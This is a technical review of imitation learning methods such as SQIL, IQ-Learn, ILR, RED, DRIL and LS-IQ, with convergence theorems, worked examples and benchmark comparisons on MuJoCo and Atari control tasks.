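*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports the most detailed recent results. Causal imitation learning addresses cases where correlations in the demonstrations can mislead the learner, for instance because the expert could see something the learner cannot. In the first of four settings, SQIL succeeded 80.2 percent of the time, about the same as GAIL (80.5 percent) and well above BC (47.7 percent). In the other three, SQIL's success rate was zero, while GAIL reached 40.0 and 38.4 percent in two of them and BC reached 30.6 percent in one.

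SQIL can fail completely where cruder methods partly succeed. The constant rewards probably don't cause these failures, since a causal version of SQIL scored between 82.6 and 90.7 percent and had the highest success rate in three of the four settings.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The table sets out the comparisons on Atari and MuJoCo.

| Study | Tasks | Demonstrations | SQIL code | Result for SQIL |
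|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Three Atari games | 20 | Their own | Beat BC and the main version of GAIL |
| Reddy and colleagues | Two MuJoCo tasks | A small number | Their own | Beat BC, about equal to GAIL |
| Garg and colleagues | Atari | 20 | Original public code | IQ-Learn 3 to 7 times higher |
| Garg and colleagues | Five MuJoCo tasks | 1 | Not specified | Not competitive, no scores given |
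| Al-Hafez and colleagues | Five MuJoCo tasks | 1 to 25 | MushroomRL version | LS-IQ equal or better |
| *RIZE* | Four MuJoCo tasks | 3 and 10 | LS-IQ code | Behind RIZE, failed on Humanoid |

Some of the published results only seem to conflict. Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with BC and GAIL, and a method can beat both and still be far behind IQ-Learn. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, GAIL and ValueDICE, another earlier method, still scored close to random play on Atari after a million steps. With one demonstration on Humanoid, GAIL scored 233 points, about 4 percent of the expert's total. Matching GAIL in either test would not have made SQIL competitive.

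The number of demonstrations explains part of the gap on MuJoCo, where one demonstration omits most of the expert's behavior. IQ-Learn also needs enough data: *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) found that it performed poorly on Atari when given only the first tenth of a demonstration covering a single life. But the number of demonstrations cannot explain the gap between SQIL and IQ-Learn on Atari, since both had 20.

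Tuning may matter more there. For IQ-Learn on Atari, Garg and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0.0001 and found that values up to 0.001 worked well. SQIL as published uses a reward of 1 and a temperature of 1, which makes the policy much more random. Its λ also needs tuning, since Reddy and colleagues changed it from 1 to 0.000001 between tasks. A comparison that keeps the defaults may understate what SQIL can do, although having to retune λ over six orders of magnitude is a drawback.

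Al-Hafez and colleagues also used a stronger HalfCheetah expert than Garg and colleagues did, with a score of 12,329 compared with 5,098. An agent that matched the weaker expert would reach only 41 percent of the stronger one's score, so normalized results from the two papers are not comparable.

Other imitation learning methods, like SQIL, change rank from one laboratory to another. Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL matched the expert on a simulated humanoid and BC did not, but in tests by Garg and colleagues with 10 demonstrations, GAIL scored 372 on Humanoid and BC scored 2,057. IQ-Learn came within 2 percent of the Humanoid expert in its own paper with one demonstration, yet it was among the baselines that failed on Humanoid in the *RIZE* experiments with 3 and 10 demonstrations. Results that vary this much between implementations are good evidence about particular programs and settings,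 but much weaker evidence about the constant rewards themselves.

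## When are constant rewards provably enough to recover the expert?

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they had not proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy, even with unlimited demonstrations. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a result for a close relative of SQIL that also uses rewards of 1 and 0. The proof assumes a deterministic expert, and the result fails without that assumption.

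### One fixed reward for each state-action pair

Ciosek's algorithm, imitation learning by reinforcement learning (ILR), is very short. The learner sets

r(s,a) = 1 if the pair (s,a) appears in the demonstrations, and 0 otherwise,

and then runs any reinforcement learning method on this reward.

SQIL labels each transition by whether it came from the expert or the agent, so the effective reward for a state-action pair changes with the agent's behavior. ILR gives a demonstrated pair a reward of 1 regardless of which one produced it. This reward stays the same throughout training, which makes ILR much easier to analyze.

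SQIL's labels are more practical, though. ILR has to check whether each state-action pair the agent tries is in the demonstrations. This is a simple lookup when there are few states, but with continuous states the agent will almost never repeat a demonstrated pair exactly. SQIL doesn't need this check because it stores the demonstrations and the agent's own transitions separately.

### What the theorem requires

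Ciosek considers tasks that never end, with finitely many states and actions, and judges a policy by its average reward per step. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic.
- Under the expert's policy, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the sequence of states has no fixed period.
- The learner's final policy also has the properties in the second assumption.

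The expert's states then settle into the same long-run distribution from any starting point. The mixing time τ is the number of steps needed to get within a total variation distance of 1/4 of that distribution from the worst starting state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

Suppose the demonstrations contain N consecutive steps of the expert's behavior, where

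N ≥ max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} τ³/η²

and |S| is the number of states. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run distribution of the learner's state-action pairs is within η of the expert's in total variation. For any true reward between 0 and 1, the learner's average is at most η below the expert's. As N grows, η can shrink towards zero, which is the property Reddy and colleagues had not proved for SQIL.

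The guarantee is very loose for realistic amounts of data. With 100 states, a mixing time of 10, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires eight billion demonstration steps.

The second assumption is also awkward, because imitation learners usually go wrong in states the expert never visits. It excludes even the cart example, where the expert never leaves the lane. The proof seems to need only that the expert's policy would settle into the same long-run pattern from any starting state. An expert meets this weaker condition if it would also steer left from the verge.

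### Why the proof works

1. Let m be the share of the expert's long-run behavior made up of pairs that are missing from the demonstrations. Standard results on Markov chains show that m is probably small when N is large, with a bound that shrinks roughly as √(|S|τ/N).
2. The expert's policy would earn 1 − m per step on ILR's reward. The learner maximizes that reward, so it earns at least as much.
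3. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so each state has at most one rewarded action. The learner can earn the reward only by doing what the expert would do, which means it departs from the expert on at most a share m of its steps.
4. These departures divide the learner's run into stretches of expert behavior. A stretch may start in an unusual state, but following the expert's policy leads back to the expert's usual mix of states. This costs at most 4τ in total reward per stretch.

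Together, the losses from departures and recoveries leave the learner's true average reward at most m(1 + 4τ) below the expert's. This per-step shortfall doesn't grow with the length of the run. A cloned policy can enter an unfamiliar state and stay there permanently, but an ILR agent that did so would receive no reward from then on, so the optimal policy avoids it.

The last two steps of the proof are useful even if training stops before it finds the best policy. If an ILR agent earns 0.99 per step and τ is 5, its true reward is at most 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 below the expert's. The learner can therefore judge its progress without seeing the true reward. On Hopper, Ciosek found a nearly linear relation between the constructed reward and the true one during the first 50,000 steps of training. SQIL has no direct equivalent, because the agent's own transitions always get 0.

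The theorem addresses how many demonstrations are needed, but not how much interaction with the environment. It assumes that the solver finds the best policy, which could take a very long time if the agent receives no reward until it happens to reach a demonstrated state-action pair. The theorem also leaves out the entropy bonus, which would keep the learned policy partly random.

Ciosek writes that SQIL has no theoretical guarantee of any kind. Part of the argument for ILR carries over to SQIL, though neither paper says so. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the agent already behaves exactly like the expert, and the learner uses a hard maximum and can set each Q-value separately. With plentiful data, SQIL's effective reward is then 1/(1 + λ) for every state-action pair the expert uses and 0 for any other pair the agent has tried. This is ILR's reward multiplied by a constant, so the expert's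 policy is still optimal, and matching the expert is stable in this sense. But this does not show that training reaches the expert's policy, because the effective reward keeps changing during training.

### How ILR compares in practice

Ciosek tested ILR on four simulated robots in the physics simulator PyBullet. Exact matches to demonstrated state-action pairs are rare when states are continuous, so the experiments instead used a reward of 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair, which the theorem doesn't cover.

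ILR, SQIL and GAIL all used the same soft actor-critic code and trained for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. With 16 demonstrated episodes, all three worked well, but BC did not. With fewer demonstrations, ILR was still competitive, and on the Ant robot it reached top performance with less data than the others. On Hopper, training took 99 minutes for ILR, 95 for SQIL and 214 for GAIL, which also trains a discriminator.

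SQIL did better in this experiment than in most of the later comparisons. Ciosek left the entropy bonus out of the actor's updates but reports that including it made no difference, so the omission does not seem to explain SQIL's better result. The experiment gives little reason, on performance alone, to choose between a fixed reward and SQIL's source-dependent labels.

### Two experts with the same reward

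In a one-step problem with two actions, a and b, one expert might choose a with probability 0.8, while another might choose each action with probability 0.5. Once the demonstrations include both actions, ILR gives each a reward of 1, whichever expert supplied the demonstrations.

Both actions are equally good for a learner that maximizes this reward. A soft policy chooses each half the time, at any temperature, which matches the second expert but not the first. If the task's true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, the first expert averages 0.8 and the soft policy averages 0.5. A learner that happens to settle on b averages 0.

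More data makes this worse. With five demonstrations from the 80/20 expert, there is a 33 percent chance that b never appears, in which case the learner always chooses a. With 20 demonstrations, that chance is about 1 percent, and the learner almost always ends up with equal rewards for a and b.

Ciosek gives a more general reason why the expert must be deterministic. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to return a stochastic one.

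An entropy bonus removes this particular obstacle. With rewards of log 0.8 for action a and log 0.2 for action b, the soft policy at temperature 1 chooses a exactly 80 percent of the time. But setting those rewards requires knowing how often the expert chose each action, and a reward of 1 for every demonstrated pair discards that information. SQIL's effective reward retains some of it because the reward depends on how often each action appears in the demonstrations.

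### Rewards for staying near the expert

For finite problems, ILR uses the same reward as an earlier method from *Random Expert Distillation* (RED) by Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019). That paper starts with a thought experiment about a deterministic expert and a discrete set of actions. If the reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other, an agent trained on it can imitate the expert exactly. However, this reward covers every state, and demonstrations cannot supply it for states the expert never visits.

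To handle continuous actions, RED estimates how close a pair is to the demonstrations. It trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, using only the expert's state-action pairs. The prediction error L(s,a) tends to be small for pairs like the expert's and larger elsewhere. The agent's reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σL(s,a)),

where σ is a positive constant that Wang and colleagues choose so that most demonstrated pairs get a reward close to 1. Unlike a strict reward of 1 or 0, this gives partial credit for nearly matching the expert.

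Wang and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for the learned policy. They acknowledge that a stochastic expert might use every action in every state, which would make the reward flat, and respond that BC would succeed anyway with unlimited data. That defense is reasonable, but with the 80/20 expert the problem appears after only a few demonstrations.

RED's results were mixed. On a simulated driving task with one human demonstration, it drove an average distance of 4,825 without a collision, compared with 1,033 for BC, 795 for GAIL and 7,485 for the expert. RED also had an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,072 and GAIL scored 4,516, even though RED started from a cloned policy and GAIL did not. The researchers suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration better than a fixed one.

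Later papers report related weaknesses. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when demonstrations are scarce. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that RED can perform poorly when the agent's initial behavior is far from the expert's. The 2025 method also estimates the agent's distribution, so it is closer to SQIL in that its reward doesn't depend on the demonstrations alone.

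Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control*, arrived at constant rewards differently, starting from the objective of inverse reinforcement learning. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, describe the method as fitting a Q-function that classifies whether the agent can reach demonstrated states from its current state. Sasaki and colleagues report that it was competitive with GAIL in experiments and needed far fewer interactions with the environment.

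### Adding a cloning loss

Brantley and colleagues' method, DRIL, combines a reward for familiar behavior with BC. It trains several policies on random resamples of the demonstrations. These policies tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so DRIL penalizes an action by the variance of the probabilities they give it. In practice, the agent gets a reward of 1 if this variance is within the normal range for the demonstrations and −1 if it is above. The agent also keeps training on the BC loss.

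The BC loss handles experts that take different actions in the same state. Brantley and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states, s0 to s3, where only s3 gives a true reward. The agent starts in s1. The demonstrator always moves forward, except that in s2 it moves back 10 percent of the time. With enough demonstrations, RED treats both moves in s2 as familiar, so it doesn't penalize a policy that always moves back from s2, even though that policy alternates between s1 and s2 forever and never reaches the reward. The BC loss does penalize this policy, because the demonstrator moves forward from s2 90 percent of the time.

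DRIL also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, and optimization brings any cost within ε of its minimum. The learner's total cost over T steps then exceeds the expert's by at most

3uκεT,

where u limits how much one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The coefficient κ depends on how well the demonstrations cover the states the agent might reach.

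κ is the lowest value that a ratio can take over all choices of a region of states. The numerator is the largest factor by which any policy in the class could visit a state inside the region more often than the expert does. The denominator is the smallest variance among the trained policies outside the region.

In a three-state problem like the Loop MDP, the expert visits s0 and s1 but never s2. If the region is s0 and s1, no policy visits either state more often than the expert, so the factor is 1. The trained policies have no data in s2, and Brantley and colleagues model their probabilities there as uniform between 0 and 1. This gives a variance of about 1/12, so κ is at most about 12. The penalty for a wrong action is 1, so u = 1 and the bound is 36εT. For the same ε, this is lower than BC's worst-case bound of εT² when episodes are longer than 36 steps.

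The guarantee does not require a deterministic expert. But it treats the costs as expectations that the learner can minimize almost perfectly, so it doesn't give the number of demonstrations the learner needs.

### What does practice add to cloning?

In finite problems, BC already recovers the expert when given unlimited demonstrations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves this for a version that smooths the observed frequencies:

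π(a|s) = (count of a in s + 1) / (count of s + number of actions),

with separate counts for each time step. If the 80/20 expert gives 100 demonstrations and 80 of them choose a, the clone chooses a with probability 81/102, or 79.4 percent.

The paper measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the clone's action distributions, summed over an episode. With |S| states, |A| actions and N demonstrated episodes of H steps, this error is at most on the order of |S||A|H/N, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for stochastic experts too, and the paper proves that the rate is nearly optimal. Since the summed error equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole episodes, the clone's occupancy approaches the expert's as N grows.

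A proof that SQIL matches the expert with unlimited demonstrations would thus show only that it does as well as BC in these problems. The case for using SQIL in practice depends on how it performs with limited demonstrations.

For a deterministic expert, a short calculation gives the usual bound for cloning. At any given step, the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration contains at that step is at most about |S|/N. Over a whole episode, it is at most about |S|H/N. If such a state ruins the rest of the episode, the loss is at most H, so the expected loss is at most about

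|S|H²/N.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes MIMIC-MD, a method that knows exactly how actions change the state. This is the most that any amount of practice could teach a learner about the dynamics. Its expected loss is at most of order

min{H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N}.

With 50 states, 100 steps per episode and 10,000 demonstrations, the cloning bound is 50 out of a possible 100, while the MIMIC-MD bound is 5, ignoring constants. These are upper limits on the loss, so they do not show that cloning would do ten times worse. The H² factor in the cloning bound reflects learning a separate policy for each time step, which Foster and colleagues' linear result avoids.

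Practice in the environment matters most when the agent can get stuck or starts somewhere unfamiliar. In a task that never ends, the cloning bound above gives no useful guarantee because H is infinite, whereas Ciosek's bound depends on the mixing time. Ciosek's guarantee also holds from any starting state, which fits the Car Racing and Lunar Lander experiments, where SQIL had a large advantage over BC only when the agent started outside the demonstrated states.

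Brantley and colleagues saw the same pattern in their three-state problem, which they ran 500 times with episodes of up to 500 steps. BC did well on average but failed badly in some runs, especially with few demonstrations. DRIL's losses stayed low in every run, even with a single demonstration. On Atari, DRIL beat BC in most comparisons, often by a wide margin.

On continuous control tasks, mostly in PyBullet, the advantage was much smaller. BC matched the expert on several with only three demonstrations, and DRIL did about as well as BC on most. Yet Ciosek found that BC performed poorly on PyBullet tasks even with 16 demonstrated episodes. The two papers used different experts and cloning code, so it is hard to say how much of BC's poor performance in Ciosek's tests comes from cloning itself.

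With a deterministic expert, interacting with the environment may add little even when demonstrations are scarce. In *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024), two interactive methods only matched behavioral cloning on a continuous grid world with a single demonstration, even when random disturbances pushed the agent off course.

### Sufficient conditions

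Each set of conditions below is enough to guarantee close imitation. The first three concern constant or nearly constant rewards, and the last concerns behavioral cloning alone.

- **A fixed reward of 1 for the expert's action in every state.** Wang and colleagues' thought experiment requires a deterministic expert, discrete actions, and a solver that finds the best policy. The reward must also be available in states the expert never visits.
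- **A fixed reward of 1 on demonstrated pairs only.** Ciosek's theorem requires a deterministic expert, finitely many states and actions, the mixing conditions on both policies, and a solver that maximizes average reward without an entropy bonus. With N ≥ max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} τ³/η² steps of demonstration, the learner is within η of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **A reward for familiar behavior, plus a BC loss.** Brantley and colleagues' theorem requires discrete actions, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and near-perfect optimization. The excess cost is at most 3uκεT, which is a useful limit only if κ is small. The expert may be stochastic.
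- **BC without any reward.** *Demonstration-Regularized RL* requires finitely many states and actions, and independent demonstrations of a fixed length. The expert may be stochastic, and the divergence from the expert over an episode falls roughly as |S||A|H/N.

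## Why can SQIL settle away from the expert, and what repairs have been tried?

None of those guarantees covers SQIL as published, because its policy stays partly random and its effective reward changes as the agent learns. In a problem with one state and two actions, both effects can be calculated exactly, and they leave SQIL well short of the expert even with unlimited data. Later methods change the labels to fix this, but some of these changes have less effect than their descriptions suggest.

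### Two actions in one state

Suppose a task has a single state, and both actions, A and B, return the agent to it. The expert chooses A with probability p, and the agent chooses A with probability x. Each supplies half of every batch, λ is 1, and the agent's data always come from its current policy. This example and the calculations based on it are not in the papers.

The effective rewards are

r_A = p / (p + x) and r_B = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − x)).

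Both actions lead to the same state, so the future is worth the same after either one, and Q_A − Q_B equals r_A − r_B whatever the discount factor. The soft policy then requires

x = sigmoid((r_A − r_B) / temperature), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The agent's policy determines the rewards it is trained on, so a solution is a policy that training on those rewards leaves unchanged.

If the expert always chooses A, the rewards match those in the earlier one-step problem, and the agent again chooses A 64.7 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 99.3 percent at temperature 0.1. If the expert chooses A 80 percent of the time, the agent does so 56.7 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 72.9 percent at temperature 0.1.

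Behavioral cloning (BC) minimizes −p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x), which is lowest at x = p, so it recovers both experts exactly. The example suits BC because the policy cannot drift into unfamiliar states, so it shows the effect of SQIL's labels in the absence of drift.

| Method | Expert always A, temperature 1 | Expert always A, temperature 0.1 | Expert 80% A, temperature 1 | Expert 80% A, temperature 0.1 |
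|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| SQIL | 64.7% | 99.3% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| SQIL with λ = 0.01 | 73.0% | Over 99.9% | 50.4% | 53.9% |
| SQIL, half the agent's data from an old random policy | 65.3% | 99.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% |

### The entropy bonus

With a fixed reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, a soft policy at temperature 1 chooses A 73.1 percent of the time. So when the expert always chooses A, the entropy bonus alone lowers the agent's rate from 100 percent to 73.1 percent. The falling effective reward lowers it further, to 64.7 percent.

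IQ-Learn also has an entropy bonus. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method converges to stays close to the expert's but may not equal it, which they attribute to the regularization. In the two-action problem at temperature 1, with a penalty of strength c = 0.5 on the expert's rewards only, IQ-Learn would choose A 68 percent of the time when the expert chooses it 80 percent of the time. It would exactly match an expert that always chooses A, because nothing limits how negative the reward for B can become. If the agent's rewards were penalized as well, with the same c and equal shares, the agent would choose A only 89 percent of the time when the expert always does, as SQIL would at a temperature of 0.25.

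The obvious remedy is to lower the temperature, which sets the weight on entropy. *RIZE* argues that imitation needs little entropy because the demonstrations already supply the right actions. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it used a weight of 0.05 and reports that larger values can destabilize training and make the policy collapse. The argument is weaker for states outside the demonstrations, where a SQIL agent still has to discover which actions lead back to demonstrated states.

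### The falling reward

If the expert always chooses action A, the agent's incentive to choose A shrinks as it does so more often. The effective reward for A is 0.67 when the agent picks at random and 0.5 when it matches the expert.

A small λ prevents almost all of this decay. With λ = 0.01, the reward for A stays above 0.99, and the agent comes within 0.2 percentage points of the 73.1 percent that a fixed reward gives. But with the same setting, the agent imitates the 80/20 expert poorly, because both actions have effective rewards close to 1 and it chooses them almost equally often.

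The decay is therefore useful as well as harmful. With the 80/20 expert and λ = 1, choosing A too often lowers the reward for A and raises the reward for B. The two rewards are equal only at x = 0.8, so the agent approaches the expert's proportions as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.01, it chooses A 79.1 percent of the time. Ciosek's rewards are fixed, so they don't correct the agent this way.

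Reddy and colleagues respond to the decay by stopping training once the squared soft Bellman error has settled at its minimum. That error is available without the true reward, but it is a poor guide to how well the agent imitates. With λ = 1, deterministic transitions and a separate Q-value for each state-action pair, the lowest loss that any Q-function can reach is

Σ d_E d_agent / (d_E + d_agent),

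where d_E and d_agent are again the sampling frequencies. If the agent never does anything the expert does, Q can fit every label perfectly and the loss can fall to 0. If the agent matches the expert, every pair has as many labels of 1 as of 0, and the loss cannot fall below 0.5. Better imitation thus raises the lowest possible loss.

A settled loss shows that Q has stopped changing much, but not that the agent has reached its best policy. A loss near 0.5 wouldn't prove success either, since a network that can't distinguish the expert's transitions from the agent's would also produce it. A researcher with the task's score can see when performance peaks, but SQIL is meant for tasks without a score.

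There is also some disagreement about whether stopping is enough. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Barde and co-authors for the claim that SQIL's performance degrades sharply, and they attribute this to its fixed discriminator. The calculation above suggests a milder decline, because the effective reward levels off at 0.5.

Memorization could explain a steeper decline, although nobody has tested this here. With continuous states, the agent's transitions rarely match the expert's exactly. A large network could learn to output an implied reward of 1 on the few demonstrated transitions and 0 on near-copies of them in the agent's data. The agent's good behavior would then have an effective reward close to 0, even with balanced batches. That behavior could still gain value from states near the demonstrations, but only to the extent that the network generalized from the demonstrations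 to those states.

### Old data in the buffer

The calculations so far assume that the agent's data come from its current policy. If half came instead from an early policy that chose A and B equally often, the data would contain fewer choices of A, which would keep the reward for A slightly higher. With an expert that always chooses A and a temperature of 1, the agent would then choose A 65.3 percent of the time, up from 64.7 percent.

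With the 80/20 expert, old data in the buffer can make the agent choose A more often than the expert does. At temperature 0.1, the agent chooses A 84.1 percent of the time. SQIL compares the expert with everything in the buffer, so the current policy compensates for the early policy, which chose A too rarely, by choosing it too often. At a temperature close to 0, the agent would always choose A. A would still make up only 75 percent of the buffer, less than the expert's 80 percent, so it would keep the higher effective reward.

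Reddy and colleagues discarded old transitions once the buffer was full, which eventually removes this error if the policy has stopped changing. The buffer's size therefore affects which policy SQIL reaches.

### Does SQIL have a convergence point?

Garg and colleagues make a stronger criticism in the appendix to IQ-Learn. In IQ-Learn, the best reward for a given policy is a function of the ratio between the agent's occupancy and the expert's. They write that SQIL's reward instead depends randomly on whether a sample comes from the agent or the expert, so that the solution shifts with the sampling and "a unique convergence point does not exist".

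This confuses the label on one sample with the reward that Q learns. For a given buffer, the labels on a state-action pair have a definite average, and minimizing squared error fits that average. With λ = 1 and fresh data, it is

ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_agent) = 1 / (1 + ρ_agent/ρ_E),

which is a function of the same ratio that IQ-Learn uses. Random batches add noise around this value, as they do in any method that trains on samples.

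The criticism would also apply to IQ-Learn. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that the form of IQ-Learn that penalizes both sets of rewards is equivalent to fitting two fixed labels, one for each source. If such labels ruled out convergence, IQ-Learn would fail to converge in the continuous control experiments that Garg and colleagues present as a success.

The two-action problem has exactly one solution at each temperature. As x increases, r_A never rises and r_B never falls, so the right side of the equation never increases. The left side does increase, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of x.

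The same is true of larger problems with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the agent's data are fresh and follow its occupancy, λ is 1, and the learner can set each Q-value separately. Consider the quantity

Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E + ρ_agent) + temperature × H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, scaled like the occupancies. The derivative of the first term with respect to ρ_agent is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_agent), which is SQIL's effective reward. Both terms are concave in the agent's occupancy, so a policy is optimal for the rewards its own data produce exactly when it maximizes the whole quantity. The entropy term is strictly concave, which means that only one policy does so.

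Apart from a constant, the first term is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's occupancy and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. This divergence is zero only when the agent's occupancy matches the expert's. If both start in the same states, the solution approaches the expert's occupancy as the temperature falls to 0. Under these conditions, the falling reward weakens the incentive to match the expert, so the entropy bonus has more effect, but it does not move the solution away from the expert by itself.

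But training may not find the solution, even when there is only one. If the agent discards its old data each round, collects a large fresh sample and fits Q completely, its policy can swing between extremes. With the 80/20 expert at temperature 0.1, an agent that starts by choosing A 50 percent of the time would choose it 96 percent of the time in the next round, then 2 percent, then almost 100, then less than 1, because each update overcorrects for the previous policy. If the agent instead keeps the data from every round with equal weight, the values after the initial 50 percent are 96, 72 and 73 percent, and they soon settle near 72.9 percent.

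So Garg and colleagues may be right to expect instability near convergence, although in this example delayed feedback causes it rather than random labels. The old data that bias the policy also dampen the swings. Small gradient steps would dampen them too, and at temperature 1 the agent settles within a few rounds even without old data.

### AdRIL: labels that change between rounds

AdRIL keeps SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 and adds a negative reward for rollouts from earlier rounds, with a magnitude proportional to 1/k, where k is the round number.

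Shrinking the penalties keeps the combined weight of the old rollouts about the same. By round 10, there are about ten times as many of them as after the first round, but the penalty on each is a tenth as large. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with an average of past policies rather than only the latest one. The same kind of averaging stopped the swings in the two-action example.

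AdRIL's advantage over SQIL is clearest when state-action pairs don't repeat, because SQIL's effective reward then adapts only if the network averages the labels of similar transitions.

Swamy and colleagues also show that no reward-matching method can in general do better than a loss proportional to the episode length T. In their example, called CLIFF, one wrong action on the first step drops the agent into a state it can never leave, even if a better discriminator penalizes the fall. If the agent takes that action with probability ε, it loses about ε per step on average, or εT over the episode.

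### LS-IQ: a negative label and a fixed value

Al-Hafez and colleagues' method, LS-IQ, changes both of SQIL's rewards. With equal weight on the two sources and a penalty strength of 0.5, the expert's reward is 2 and the agent's is −2. The negative sign matters only when episodes can end. In a task that never ends, these rewards are equivalent to raising SQIL's expert reward to 4. In the two-action problem at temperature 1, this change would make the agent choose A 89 percent of the time instead of 65 when the expert always chooses A, and 67 percent instead of 57 for the 80/20 expert.

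Their second change affects how Q learns the expert's values. An agent that received the expert's reward r_max at every step forever would collect

Q_max = r_max / (1 − γ),

which is 200 for a reward of 2 and γ = 0.99. LS-IQ pulls the Q-value of every demonstrated pair directly towards this number. On the agent's data, it still uses the usual target, r_min + γV(s′), where r_min is the agent's label. The loss is

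α E_expert[(Q − Q_max)²] + (1 − α) E_agent[(Q − (r_min + γV(s′)))²],

with α = 0.5 in their experiments. LS-IQ keeps the entropy bonus out of this Q-function and can estimate it with a separate network.

The change was made because the usual squared error barely constrains the overall level of Q, especially in repetitive tasks such as walking, where demonstrations stop at a time limit. If every Q-value is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the implied reward is only 0.1 too high, which adds 0.01 to the squared error. Under the fixed target, the same mistake on a demonstrated state-action pair adds 100.

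Al-Hafez and colleagues justify the fixed target by intuition and leave the question of why it matters so much to future work. The two-action problem suggests one answer. Suppose the expert and the agent both always choose A, and V is the largest Q-value in the state. With the usual targets, the labels 2 and −2 average to 0, so A has an implied reward of 0. With the fixed target, the best Q_A solves

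Q_A = ½ × 200 + ½ × (−2 + 0.99 Q_A),

which gives about 196. The implied reward is then 196.04 × (1 − 0.99), or about 1.96, almost the full label of 2. Action B has an implied reward of −2 under both versions, so the fixed target nearly doubles the advantage of A, from 2 to 3.96. It largely cancels the decay that otherwise comes with successful imitation.

The drawback of this fixed target is a bias towards the demonstrations, which the researchers acknowledge. Every demonstrated action has the same target value, whatever happens afterwards. If an expert once stumbled and took ten steps to recover, LS-IQ would pull the value of the stumble towards 200, as it does for every other demonstrated action. The usual target would at least account for the state that followed.

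LS-IQ also makes two smaller changes. It clips its value targets to the range the labels allow, which is −200 to 200 in this example, and it caps the entropy bonus on the expert's states at a running average of the largest entropy seen on the agent's states. Without this cap, training the policy repeatedly on a small set of demonstrations can distort the bonus in states the agent never visits.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested a version on Humanoid without the fixed target, the clipping, or their special handling of final states, which they describe as equivalent to SQIL with symmetric labels. Some seeds performed reasonably well, but Q-values exploded and results varied widely. In separate tests on five MuJoCo tasks, with five demonstrations and five seeds, the versions with both the fixed target and the entropy cap did best. The entropy cap mattered most on Humanoid, where LS-IQ used a high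 temperature. These results are shown as learning curves, without a table of final scores, but they support the fixed target more strongly than the extra networks, which had little effect.

### Adding a discriminator to SQIL

*Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* addresses the reward of 0 that SQIL gives the agent for acting like the expert. Its method, DSQIL, trains a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. It then uses these rewards:

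- D/2 + 1/2 on the expert's transitions
- D/2 on the agent's transitions

The paper describes SQIL's zero rewards for expert-like behavior as possible noise in learning. DSQIL gives an agent that matches the expert a reward of 0.25 per step instead of 0, and gives the expert's own transitions 0.75 instead of 1.

On average, though, nothing has changed. With balanced batches and an ideal discriminator, a share D of the samples of any pair comes from the expert. The pair's effective reward is

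D × (D/2 + 1/2) + (1 − D) × D/2 = D,

which is also SQIL's effective reward at λ = 1. The paper does not point this out. In the two-action problem, DSQIL would choose A 64.7 percent of the time when the expert always does, exactly as SQIL would.

Any benefit must come from differences in how the two methods learn. The expert's and agent's labels for the same pair differ by 0.5 instead of 1, so the labels have a quarter of the variance. The discriminator may also generalize differently from the Q-network. If it gives similar scores to similar transitions, the agent gets some reward for near-copies of the demonstrations, which would help if the Q-network were memorizing the labels.

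The experiments compare BC, SQIL and DSQIL on three MuJoCo tasks with 2 to 32 demonstrations. Each agent trained for 500 episodes, and the scores come from 50 test episodes afterwards. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | SQIL | DSQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2,767 | 3,002 | 2,887 |
| Hopper | 32 | 3,241 | 3,288 | 3,273 |
| Walker2D | 2 | 797 | 2,112 | 3,521 |
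| Walker2D | 32 | 3,757 | 3,906 | 3,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 382 | 114 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 599 | 144 | 1,608 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 2,622 | 1,874 | 4,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 3,351 | 4,637 | 4,714 |

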